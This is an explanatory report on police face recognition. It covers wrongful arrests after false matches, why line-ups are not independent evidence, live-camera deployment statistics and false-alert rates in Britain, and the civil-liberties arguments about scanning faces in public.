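To build a photo line-up, police surround the suspect's picture with "fillers", pictures of people they know to be innocent who look like the suspect. If a face search led police to an innocent suspect, he is in the line-up because he looks like the culprit, whereas the fillers were chosen because they look like him. He is therefore likely to be the person in the line-up who most resembles the face the witness remembers.

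Suppose police hold 200 line-ups, half with the culprit and half with an innocent suspect, and witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time when he is there. Innocent suspects whom police found through something unrelated to looks, such as a tip about a car, would resemble the culprit no more than the fillers do. Witnesses might then pick somebody 30% of the time, and pick the suspect in one-sixth of those cases, or 5% overall. If police found the innocent suspects through a face search instead, witnesses might pick them 40% of the time.

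| How police found the suspects | Culprits picked | Innocent suspects picked | Share of picked suspects who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip unrelated to looks | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 92% |
| Face search | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60% |

Before the line-up, a suspect in either row had a 50% chance of being guilty. If police found the suspect through a tip, the witness's choice multiplies the odds of guilt by 60/5, or 12. If they found him through a face search, it multiplies the odds by only 60/40, or 1.5. If witnesses picked the lookalike as often as the culprit, their choice would not change the odds at all. The percentages are invented, but the argument depends only on witnesses picking a lookalike more often than they would pick an innocent suspect found some other way.

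A face recognition match and a line-up identification depend on much of the same resemblance, so a warrant should not treat them as two independent pieces of evidence. The same is true when an officer compares the two pictures and agrees with the software. The ACLU found that witnesses had picked the lookalike from a line-up in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests it knew of in the United States. Evidence unrelated to the face, such as a payment, a phone's location or a number plate, provides stronger confirmation. In Dillon's case, the plate search was the only such evidence police collected, and it pointed away from him.

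### The known cases

The American cases in the table come mainly from the ACLU's two filings, and some of the times in custody come from the Federation of American Scientists. Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes the two British arrests, and Wilding and Boffey describe the London street stop.

| Person and place | Time held | Outcome |
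|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | 10 days | He sued for malicious prosecution |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit, 2019 | 3 days | The case collapsed within weeks; he sued |
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | About 30 hours | The city paid him a settlement |
| Christopher Gatlin, St Louis, 2021 | 17 months | He took two years to clear his name |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | 11 hours | She sued |
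| Robert Dillon, Florida, 2024 | One night | Prosecutors dropped the charges; he sued |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, 2025 | 163 days | The case against her ended; she sued |
| Jalil Richardson, North Carolina | Nearly 3 months | Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026 |
| Alvi Choudhury, Southampton, 2026 | Nearly 10 hours | Police released him; he is claiming damages |
| A man in a South Wales Police case | 13 hours | Police paid damages in early 2026 |
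| Shaun Thompson, London | 30 minutes, without arrest | He brought a case against the Metropolitan Police |

The ACLU names six more people but does not say how long they were held: Kimberlee Williams, Alonzo Sawyer, Randal Quran Reid, Javier Lorenzano-Nunez, Trevis Williams and Beau Burgess. Reid was arrested in Georgia for a crime in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. The list has 15 people if it includes Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville detectives arrested in 2015 over a $50 sale of crack cocaine. Lynch said the match was false, but he could not get enough information before trial to challenge it, so his case is less certain than the others.

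The case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, which is not on the ACLU's list, brings the American total to 16. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him in 2024 for cheque fraud. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), prosecutors dropped the case after he showed he had not been at the bank, and in November 2026 a federal judge allowed his lawsuit against the detective to continue.

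Many of the probe images were poor, such as the grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face in Gatlin's case. Other evidence should have ended some cases quickly. Detroit police arrested Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the footage was not pregnant.

### The Tennessee grandmother

Angela Lipps was held longer than anyone else on the list except Gatlin, and her case shows that police may search with a photograph of someone other than the culprit. A woman had withdrawn thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota, using a fake military identity card. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar crime, searched with the photograph on a fake card, not with the bank footage, as the Fargo police chief explained in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Even a correct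 match would have identified only the person pictured on the card.

West Fargo police passed Lipps's name to Fargo detectives, who wrongly assumed that the search had included the footage. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), a detective then compared the footage with Lipps's social media pictures and driving licence, after which she became a suspect. Lipps has since sued for $10 million. The television network A&E reports her claim that the woman in the footage had a different build, facial features and tattoos. West Fargo police had the same lead but decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone with the crime in their city.

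US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after four children. The radio station NewsTalk 98.7 reports that she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before the authorities moved her to North Dakota, where they held her until Christmas Eve. Her lawyer ended the case by obtaining bank records that showed she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. She lost her home because she could not pay her bills from jail. The police chief said at first that his department had used the right safeguards. A week later he apologised for its mistakes, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open.

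### A burglary 100 miles away

In the British case that Wilding and Booth describe, the match also passed a human check. Thames Valley Police ran a search for a man filmed during a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, and the software suggested Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer. Choudhury, who has a beard, thought the clean-shaven man in the footage looked about 18. He offered evidence that he had work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but officers still took him into custody. According to Choudhury, the officers who came to interview him said they knew he was not the suspect once they had compared the footage with his picture.

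Choudhury's picture was in the gallery because police had arrested him in 2021 after somebody attacked him on a night out. They released him without taking action but kept the photograph. The second wrongful arrest produced another photograph, so a future search could return either one. Police inspectors warned in November 2026 that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, according to Bot Mutiny.

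### Many searches, few known errors

Police reply that known errors are rare compared with the number of searches and the crimes that searches help to solve. New York police made 2,878 arrests resulting from face recognition in their first five years of using it. British forces searched the Police National Database more than half a million times between 2018 and 2024. By November 2025 they had reported no wrongful arrests from those searches, according to police chiefs' documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey. Police chiefs also tell officers to treat every match as intelligence, so a false match should lead only to a few wasted enquiries.

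The number of searches is a poor basis for an error rate, because many searches produce no lead and cannot result in a wrongful arrest. In Scotland, a joint review by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, who oversees police use of biometric data, found that almost 98% of searches gave no match or lead. If one search in 1,000 led to a wrongful arrest and 2% of searches produced a lead, one lead in 20 would end in a wrongful arrest.

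The count of errors is even less reliable. Wilding and Boffey found that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. Police arrested Choudhury two months after the forces reported no wrongful arrests. Thames Valley Police apologised for his distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying that officers had based it on their own visual assessment after the match. A force that explains an arrest this way has no face recognition error to report, although officers would probably never have looked at Choudhury without the match. Another officer had told him that bias in the technology might have caused the arrest, but saw no need to raise it as a lesson for the organisation.

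Most errors come to light only if the arrested person learns that police used face recognition to identify them, can prove an alibi and finds a lawyer or a journalist. That can take years. Gatlin's arrest in August 2021 became public in January 2025, and Kimberlee Williams's arrest in June 2021 became public in April 2026. Even lawyers may have trouble finding out what happened. In June 2026, Dillon's lawyers named a Florida system that they said police had searched, but their amended complaint in July refers only to "an FRT database". The Federation of American Scientists counted nine American cases in March 2026, and the ACLU's count reached 15 by June, partly because older arrests had surfaced. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and no one has the records to estimate the true number.

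A high share of wrong candidates does not by itself mean police are arresting the wrong people. A brief by NACDL (2026), the American association of criminal defence lawyers, cites a 2020 news report in which Detroit's police chief said the software misidentified people 96% of the time. But a list of 25 candidates that includes the right person is also 96% wrong, and it may still help an investigator who checks it properly.

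It is doubtful that investigators check matches properly. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that the British inspectors found some who did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence. Some had made too few other enquiries before acting, and in a small number of cases officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on the match. Some users submitted pictures showing several faces. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found lower compliance in retrospective searches than in live ones and asked forces for better training, senior oversight and record keeping.

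Written rules treating matches only as leads did not prevent the American arrests. Jacksonville Beach police adopted such a rule in April 2022, more than two years before Dillon's arrest. It required officers to act on the department's "own identity determination" but did not define that phrase, so an officer could treat a line-up built around the match as sufficient. Osorio's lawsuit describes a similar policy in Florence.

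### Rules that followed

Detroit, where police made three of the arrests in the table, changed its rules most directly. The city settled with Robert Williams for $300,000 in 2024, according to ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026). His main argument was that the detective's warrant application had hidden from the magistrate how unreliable the match was. Detroit and Indiana now prohibit arrests based only on a face recognition result followed by a photo line-up.

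Such a rule would have stopped Dillon's arrest, because his warrant rested on exactly those two things. It is less clear whether it would have stopped Lipps's and Choudhury's arrests, because officers compared the pictures themselves instead of relying on a witness. To cover those arrests, a rule would have to require evidence that does not depend on anyone's judgement of a face.

Fargo's police chief issued a temporary order that bars detectives from using other departments' face recognition results, and promised training in how to submit images and interpret matches. Lipps's name reached Fargo detectives through such a result, but even under the order, a detective could still accept a lookalike suggested by an approved database. Edakoth and colleagues propose acting earlier, by having buyers test how well human reviewers catch each algorithm's mistakes, as well as how many mistakes it makes.

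In Jacksonville Beach, according to Dillon's original complaint, the police department neither retrained its officers nor revised its order after prosecutors dropped his case.

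## What live cameras in public places have produced

A detective who gets a match from a CCTV image has to find the person before anyone can check the match. With a live camera, the person is a few metres away and an officer can ask who they are, so a false alert usually ends in a short conversation. But police are scanning more and more people. The Metropolitan Police alone scanned about 4.65 million faces between 6 January and 16 October 2026, roughly as many as POST counted for all of England and Wales in 2024.

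### From watchlist to deletion

The Metropolitan Police draws up a "bespoke" watchlist no more than 24 hours before each deployment, according to its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026). But its log of every deployment, *MPS LFR DEPLOYMENTS 2026* (2026), shows that the lists barely change in length from place to place. On 6 March, the list had 17,246 people for Croydon and 17,233 for Kingston. This suggests that the lists draw mostly on one pool of people wanted across London. Cambridgeshire Police were more selective, with lists of 579 and 577 people for two operations in Peterborough.

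Officers then park a camera van, or switch on cameras fixed to lampposts, usually on a high-crime street and sometimes at an event such as a football match. In every Met deployment in 2026, a similarity score of 0.64 or more between a passer-by and someone on the list set off an alert. An officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. According to ADS's *Met makes arrest milestone using LFR*, officers who approach someone make further checks, such as looking up court orders, before deciding whether to make an arrest.

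The system immediately deletes the data of people who match nobody. Images linked to an alert can be kept a little longer. Cambridgeshire Police delete them straight after use or within 24 hours, according to McMillan (2026) in *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US*.

A correct alert often ends without an arrest, because watchlists include people whom police are not looking to arrest. Many are registered sex offenders or convicted stalkers, whom officers stop to check that they are obeying court conditions. The Metropolitan Police reports in *Arrest landmark for Met officers using live facial recognition* that it finds a breach 21% of the time. In one case, officers in Denmark Hill stopped a 73-year-old sex offender who was with a six-year-old girl, in breach of a court order. He was later sentenced to two years in prison. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police stopped 86 registered sex offenders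 and arrested seven for breaches, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The software had also recognised the other 79 correctly, but police had no reason to arrest them.

### Faces, alerts and arrests

The Met's log for 2026 covers 295 deployments, which produced 2,878 alerts and 1,496 arrests. About 310 more alerts led to some other outcome, and more than 1,000, over a third of the total, led to no action. Deployments averaged about five arrests each, or roughly one an hour.

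Other forces have had much lower yields:

| Deployments | Faces scanned | Arrests | Arrests per 100,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notting Hill Carnival, August 2026 | 293,000 | 129 | 44 |
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 173 | 37 |
| All Met deployments, January to October 2026 | 4.65 million | 1,496 | 32 |
| Essex, 22 deployments | 353,000 | 57 | 16 |
| Suffolk, August 2026 | 80,000 | 4 | 5 |
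| Norwich, 21 November 2026 | 7,000 | 0 | 0 |
| British Transport Police, London stations | 330,000 | 0 | 0 |

The Essex figures come from ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026), which attributes them to the National Physical Laboratory. The other East Anglian results come from local reports relayed in two issues of Crow's Nest, a daily newsletter on surveillance, *Suffolk Constabulary will deploy live…* (2026) and *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026). The station figures come from *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the cameras.

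We can conclude little from the Norwich result, because it was the city's first deployment and the cameras scanned only 7,000 faces. The Peterborough operations scanned 56,534 faces and produced ten alerts. At that rate, police in Norwich could expect one or two alerts, and would get none about 29% of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the station result. Nine of the Peterborough alerts were correct, so the same rate among 330,000 people would have produced about 52 correct alerts, but the transport police had none. Their watchlist may have been very short or badly suited to commuters, or the cameras may have missed people.

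The number of arrests depends more on the place than on the size of the crowd. On 17 July, the Met scanned about 28,600 faces in Brixton and made 16 arrests. Six days later it scanned about 50,500 at Oxford Circus and made four. A high number of arrests per face scanned could reflect a well-chosen watchlist, a good location or more wanted people living nearby.

None of these figures includes the wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert. Nobody knows who was in the crowd, so only tests with volunteers, such as the National Physical Laboratory's street test, can measure missed matches. The Met's log also leaves out the number of officers at each deployment, which is needed to compare the cameras with other ways of finding wanted people.

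### Two ways to count false alerts

The Met logged 17 false alerts in the 2026 deployments. That was 0.0004% of the faces scanned, so a passer-by had about a one in 274,000 chance of setting off a false alert. It was also 0.6% of the alerts, so about one alert in 169 was wrong, which is the rate an officer needs to know before stopping someone.

The two rates can differ enormously in the same deployment:

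| Deployments | Alerts | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Met deployments, January to October 2026 | 2,878 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| Harlesden, London, 26 June 2026 | 6 | 1 | 0.018% | 17% |
| Essex, 22 deployments | 173 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| British Transport Police, London stations | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

Measured by false alerts per face scanned, the transport police did as well as the Met, although their only alert was wrong. Almost everyone in a crowd is innocent and sets off no alert, so dividing by faces makes nearly any system look accurate. The Met's log gives only this rate, which is also easy to miscalculate. For an Uxbridge deployment in October, with one false alert among 12,308 faces, the log gives 0.00008% instead of 0.008%.

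Critics also choose which total to compare arrests with. SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition* describes the Met's results for 2025 as "just 1,010 arrests" from more than 3.5 million faces, or about three per 10,000. This low rate is not evidence of error, since few people in any crowd are wanted, but it shows how many people police scan for each arrest. That matters to anyone who considers the scan itself an intrusion.

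The Met's 0.6% share of wrong alerts may be slightly too low. Officers recorded about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed, presumably because they did not get to speak to the person, and none as false but unconfirmed. If all 50 had been false, the share would have been 2.3%, and most alerts would still have been correct.

The Essex result looks better than the laboratory tests would predict. The National Physical Laboratory measured one false alert per 5,700 walks past the camera, at the same threshold of 55 and with 18,000 people on the watchlist. At that rate, 353,000 faces would have produced about 62 false alerts, not zero. A much shorter watchlist would explain some of the difference. Some errors may also have gone unnoticed, because officers intervened after only 143 of the 173 alerts.

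*Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (Metropolitan Police, 2025) summarises the force's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025. In that period the force scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests and had ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The force says it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert from a live camera. In an earlier case, however, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false alert.

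Eight of those ten people were from Black ethnic backgrounds. According to BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the Met called the sample very small and said that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on the make-up of the crowds that walked past the cameras. If half of the people in them were Black, chance alone would produce at least eight Black people out of ten about 5.5% of the time. If a quarter were, it would do so about 0.04% of the time.

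### Crime in Croydon

For six months from October 2025, the Met used cameras mounted on street furniture at two ends of Croydon's high street. The feeds went to officers elsewhere, so the vans could be used in other places. The cameras ran only when officers were on the street to respond to alerts. In 24 operations, the Met made 173 arrests, including that of a woman who had been at large for more than 20 years. The system produced one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by.

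The Met also reported that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same period a year before, with a 21% fall in violence against women and girls. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is much weaker evidence that they prevent offences, because several other things could have caused it.

Crime in Croydon might have fallen without the cameras. If crime in similar town centres without them had fallen by 7% over the same period, only 3.5 points of Croydon's 10.5% fall could be attributed to the cameras. A controlled evaluation subtracts the change in places without cameras from the change in places with them. The Met's announcement does not name a comparison area.

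The choice of Croydon also weakens the before-and-after comparison. The Met picked it because it was a crime hotspot, and places chosen after an unusually bad period tend to improve without any help. It also cited the success of earlier deployments there. If vans were already visiting the previous winter, the comparison is between two kinds of camera deployment rather than cameras with no cameras.

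Chance could also account for part of the fall. The Met gave percentages but not numbers of offences. If there were about 1,000 offences in each period and they occurred independently, chance would typically change the total by about 4.5% from one year to the next, so a fall of 10.5% would be fairly unusual. With about 100 offences, the typical change would be 14%, and a fall of 21% or more would happen by chance about one time in 15. Real crimes come in clusters, which makes large swings more common. The Met highlighted violence against women and girls as the category with the biggest fall, and the biggest of several changes is likely to be partly due to chance.

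The cameras could still have reduced crime. The Met says that 61% of the offences linked to the arrests were committed in Croydon, so some of the people it arrested might have offended there again. Cameras on lampposts might also deter people who cannot tell whether they are on. But one arrest every 35 minutes implies that the cameras ran for only about 100 hours in six months, or roughly 2% of the time. If they caused a 10.5% fall in crime, nearly all of it must have come from arrests or deterrence whose effects lasted long after the officers left. Crime could also have moved to nearby streets.

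The Met has made the bolder claim that the technology deserves some of the credit for fewer murders across London, according to *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* in the trade publication Biometric Update. Murder is rare and has many causes, so without a comparison it is even harder to attribute a change to the cameras.

The next expansion could test whether the cameras reduce crime. The Met plans to work with councils to identify more high-crime areas and put cameras in them from 2027. If it listed suitable areas and chose at random which ones got cameras first, it could compare crime in the two groups. Measuring crime in the surrounding streets would also show whether offenders had moved.

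### More vans and fixed cameras

Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, says live face recognition had "a difficult start". The Metropolitan Police first tested it at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and began routine use in 2020. Over two days at the 2026 carnival, cameras in four places produced 221 alerts, one of which was false.

In England and Wales, the government has spent £11 million to triple the number of face recognition vans. Many forces began or resumed deployments in the autumn of 2026. In Southampton, a van led police to four arrests, according to Crow's Nest's *Southampton police deploy facial recognition* (2026). Suffolk borrowed equipment for three towns. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned a first deployment in Bath on 25 November with equipment and advice from South Wales Police. Borrowing lets a small force start without buying its own system and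 spreads the methods of the most experienced forces.

The Met wants fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, and there will be dozens, according to *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026). Press reports in October described permanent cameras for Oxford Street (Crow's Nest, *Met Police deploys live facial recognition*, 2026). But the force says the cameras "will not be permanent in any one location", because it can move them as crime patterns change (Metropolitan Police, *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, 2026). As in Croydon, the cameras would not necessarily scan faces all the time.

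Live cameras in the West End may lead to fewer arrests than those in Croydon did. In four deployments at Oxford Circus in 2026, the Met scanned about 152,000 faces and made 14 arrests, or about nine per 100,000 faces. That was one arrest every 93 minutes, compared with one every 35 minutes in Croydon. Tourists and shoppers from outside London are less likely to be on a list of people the Met wants to find.

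### Cameras in officers' hands

The Met is also testing operator-initiated face recognition, using a phone app like the one in South Wales. The public learned of the plan in February 2026, when Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, questioned the Mayor. According to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026), the Met was still stating on its website that it did not use the technology. Computer Weekly reports that the six-month pilot has about 100 devices and a budget of about £763,000. By 20 November, 100 officers were using the app on London's streets.

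Officers must explain why they are taking the picture but do not need permission, according to *Facial recognition* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. The app searches about one million custody photographs, more than 50 times as many as a live watchlist, which raises the risk of a false match. A clear, close-range picture helps, as does having the person there to answer questions. Supporters of the app say it can spare people a trip to the police station. The Mayor, Sadiq Khan, said it would let officers check the identity of someone they had stopped without arresting them.

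Officers choose whose face to search, which can introduce bias separate from any in the software. Big Brother Watch (2026) found that Black and Asian people accounted for almost one in four uses of the app in South Wales, although they make up 7% of the population. The figures reflect whom officers chose to photograph rather than how often the software was wrong, and the population is only a rough benchmark for whom police meet on patrol. Even so, a more than threefold gap needs an explanation, and an accurate algorithm would not remove it.

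Other forces are using the app too. Merseyside Police put it on 125 officers' phones in one area, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*. The Home Office says it has no plans for a national roll-out, but one of its reports describes a new national matching service that could support such searches.

### Outside Britain

Police elsewhere are adopting similar systems. In Australia, Western Australia Police were among three forces using, testing or evaluating mobile systems in autumn 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026). In India, police in Andhra Pradesh opened a command centre that combines face recognition with drones, and Delhi Police sent a van to scan crowds at the Sadar Bazar market before Diwali. In early November, India's Supreme Court issued notice on a petition against face recognition at protests.

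## The civil-liberties arguments over scanning faces in public

Critics of live face recognition object to its mistakes and to the surveillance itself. Better software weakens the first objection but can strengthen the second.

Perfect software would flag only the people on the watchlist, but it would still scan everyone else in the crowd. It would also remove a practical limit on the watchlist's length, which is the number of false alerts a longer list could produce. With 10,000 passers-by and a watchlist of 18,000, the software the National Physical Laboratory tested on the street would give about two false alerts. If false alerts rise in proportion to the list's length, a list of a million people, about the size of the gallery behind the Met's phone app, would produce about 97, too many for a few officers to handle.

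The Federation of American Scientists treats mass surveillance as a separate concern and leaves it out of its report on accuracy and bias. Official statements often address only the objection about mistakes. In November 2026 the Home Office said that its new software for retrospective searches was "without bias". Even if that is true, it addresses the fear of wrongful arrest but not the objection to police scanning crowds.

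### Anonymity in the street

People cannot leave their faces at home like a phone or change them like a stolen password. Big Brother Watch (2026), responding to a government consultation, bases its main argument on the British policing principle that people do not have to identify themselves to officers who do not suspect them of a crime. It argues that live cameras reverse this principle by checking the identity of everyone who passes. In an interview published by IPS News, a critic compares this to police stopping every passer-by to check DNA or fingerprints.

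Calling the scan an "identity check" overstates what happens to most people. If a passer-by is not on the watchlist, the software finds only that their face does not closely resemble any face on the list. It does not identify the person, and the system then deletes the data. Police also say they limit each deployment in time and place and put up signs, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*.

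Deleting the data is a good answer to the fear that police are recording where everybody goes, but a weaker one to the objection to being scanned at all, because the scan has already happened. Deletion is also only a rule, so a later government could tell police to keep the data. The rule applies only to the live system. Ordinary CCTV cameras may have filmed the same person on the same street, and police can search with those pictures afterwards.

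Supporters also point out that officers have always looked for wanted people. Neil Basu, the former head of counter-terrorism policing, sees live cameras as part of the same tradition as fingerprints and DNA. An officer who stands outside a station with a suspect's photograph also looks at every face, and few people would call that mass surveillance.

Software can check a face against far more pictures than an officer can. An officer who took one second to compare a passer-by with each picture on a Met watchlist of about 17,000 people would need almost five hours for that one person. The cost of officers' time used to limit police to looking for a few people at once, and software removes that limit. Comparing the software to an officer is therefore convincing for a short list of dangerous people but less so as the list grows.

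Big Brother Watch fears that ministers want something much broader. It quotes the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, on the Panopticon, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. She spoke of using technology to achieve the same aim, so that "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". One remark is weak evidence of policy, and the law her department proposed in November is much narrower. It would allow police to use face recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present.

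### Protest and worship

The campaign group Privacy International (2026) argues that people who know they are under surveillance may change their behaviour, distance themselves from certain groups or stay away from protests. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It can occur even if the police do nothing with the data, since a person who wrongly believes that the cameras keep a record may also stay at home.

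The best British evidence on whether police face recognition keeps people away from public places comes from the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). In January 2025, researchers invited 9,676 people from a randomly recruited panel in England and Wales to take an online survey, and 3,920 adults completed it. The researchers asked whether knowing that police were using live face recognition in a public area would affect their decision to go there. Of the respondents, 67% said it would not, 17% said they might avoid the area or spend less time in it, 4% said they would avoid it completely, and 8% said they would be more willing to go. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say that they would or might avoid the area.

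If the answers are accurate, live cameras would put off more people than they attract. But people do not always do what they tell a survey they would, and some of those who would stay away may be people the police are looking for. The question was also about public areas in general. The effect could be larger at a political march or a mosque, where being recognised reveals a person's opinions or religion.

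Most experiments on surveillance concern the internet. Festic, Buchi and colleagues found evidence from a representative sample that people censor themselves when they know someone is collecting data about what they do online. The researchers describe the loss of autonomy as subtle. Their result makes it more plausible that cameras have a chilling effect, but does not measure that effect.

Evidence that surveillance deters people from worship is mostly anecdotal. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a Brooklyn imam who said people told him they would pray at home because of a police camera outside the mosque. They were reacting to a camera, and perhaps also to years of police surveillance of Muslims, so the effect of face recognition may be larger or smaller.

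The largest study of protests, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, comes from China. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view pictures, then compared the results with the locations of 136,330 protests and with cities' purchases of face recognition. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on the number of protests in a city. Protests were rarer within 200 metres of the heaviest camera coverage, but some may have moved a few streets away. Cities with more face recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras.

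The researchers think that face recognition reduces protest mainly by helping the authorities identify organisers and stop them early, rather than by frightening people into staying at home. However, cities that are harsher towards protesters may also buy more software, which could explain the link. The finding is also weak evidence about countries where police cannot detain organisers in advance. Still, it suggests that the greatest danger to protest is what a government does after it recognises somebody, which a survey about avoiding cameras would not measure.

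Police in democracies have also used the technology against protesters. According to ICNL, a legal organisation that works on civic freedoms, New York police used face recognition to trace a protester to his home, where dozens of officers tried to force their way in without a warrant. The police accused him of shouting into a bullhorn.

The Met used live face recognition at the Unite the Kingdom march, an anti-immigration protest in London, on 16 May 2026. Statewatch (2026), which monitors civil liberties in Europe, and a Reuters report republished in Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026) both describe this as the first use at a protest. But Big Brother Watch's consultation response three months earlier had listed protests among past uses, so "first" may depend on what counts as a protest. Two days before the march, Big Brother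 Watch said the cameras would put many people off expressing their views, and that police could already detain anyone who was violent.

Supporters can reply that a marcher who is not wanted has nothing to fear from a watchlist, and that marches sometimes turn violent. In the Home Office survey, 64% of people thought live face recognition was acceptable at protests, and 79% at riots. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, has credited face recognition with 127 arrests after the 2024 summer riots, according to Solicitor News' *UK government consults on facial recognition legal framework amid privacy concerns*. Those arrests are a good argument for searching footage after a riot, but a weaker one for scanning everyone who arrives at a march, since most of them will do nothing illegal.

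### An unequal burden

Live cameras scan everyone who passes, so in one respect they are fairer than an officer who chooses whom to stop. But police still choose where to put the cameras and whose pictures to put on the watchlist.

The effects of unequal camera placement and unequal error rates multiply. If people in one neighbourhood walk past police cameras three times as often as people in another, and the software is twice as likely to flag them wrongly each time, they will set off six times as many false alerts per person. Software with equal error rates would reduce that to three times, but removing the gap would also require changing where the cameras go.

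The clearest documented case involves the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid rather than a police force. From 2012 to 2020 it used face recognition to look for shoplifters, mainly in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods. The Federation of American Scientists reports that staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl because of false matches. Regulators banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years, noting that false matches were more common in shops serving mostly Black and Asian communities.

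British police send their face recognition vans mainly to high-crime areas. In the Home Office survey, 79% thought live face recognition was always or usually acceptable in high-crime areas, compared with 36% in low-crime ones. People who live in high-crime areas are more likely to be victims of crime, so they may gain most from the arrests. Whether that gain makes up for the extra scanning depends on how much the cameras reduce crime, and the Croydon figures are weak evidence on this.

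Watchlists can add to the burden because they draw mostly on custody photographs. If police arrest people from one group more often, more of that group's photographs will be available for watchlists. False matches happen mostly within a group, so innocent people from that group will also set off more false alerts. Watchlists can also include people who are not dangerous criminals. Liberty's *Facial recognition consultation opportunity for safeguards* (2025) reports that the organisation's investigative unit found hundreds of children on watchlists, and Big Brother Watch says that police have targeted people with mental health problems.

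Trust in the police affects how people experience a scan. POST cites Amnesty International's warning that biased technology will make existing racial discrimination worse, and the 2023 Casey Review, which found institutional racism in the Met. Several of the elected officials who oversee police forces were also critical after the Cognitec test results came out. In a statement published by their association, APCC (2025), they said that police had known of the failures for some time without telling the communities affected. The officials had seen no evidence of harm in any individual case, which they attributed more to "luck" than design, but a month later police wrongly arrested Alvi Choudhury.

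### From serious crime to everyday policing

Many critics who would accept cameras used to find murderers worry that police will go on to use them for other purposes. Once a force has the vans, the software and the photographs, it can easily do so by putting different names on the watchlist.

The stated purposes of police face recognition have already widened. When the government announced ten new vans in August 2025, it said they would find suspects in the most serious offences, such as homicide and sexual violence, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Public or Private Eye?* (2025). In January 2026 it announced 40 more, to target violent and sexual offenders. By May, GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (2026) was reporting that those 40 vans would help tackle antisocial behaviour in town centres. Police also use the cameras to check on registered sex offenders whom they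 are not trying to arrest.

Immigration control is another new use. POST reports that the Home Office's Immigration Enforcement command, which is not a police force, plans to use live cameras more widely at ports to look for people who have breached deportation orders or are wanted for immigration offences.

American immigration agents already scan faces with a phone app. Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* describes a survey that he and Michael Rochlitz ran in late 2022. They asked Americans about an imaginary government system that would combine face recognition with other records to find people who broke the law. One version of the question said the system could identify people at an unauthorised protest. Karpa writes that this scenario has since become reality. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a false match by immigration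 agents could get an American citizen detained or deported.

The galleries that police search can also grow. In 2024 it emerged that British police had been running face searches on the passport database, which holds pictures of more than 45 million people. Unlike custody photographs, most of these pictures come from people who only wanted to travel. Big Brother Watch fears that the government's planned digital identity scheme could create another such database.

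None of these steps proves that the next one will be worse, and the public may support several of them. In the Home Office survey, a majority accepted live face recognition even for antisocial behaviour and fraud. The stronger complaint is that police forces and ministers have extended the technology without Parliament voting on each new purpose. A law listing the permitted purposes would answer much of this complaint, but only if Parliament did not keep adding to the list.

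### The case for use

Mahmood calls face recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. The people arrested in Croydon included suspects wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault. Sir Mark Rowley, who leads the Met, argues in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing "will fail" unless police can use technology to keep pace with criminals.

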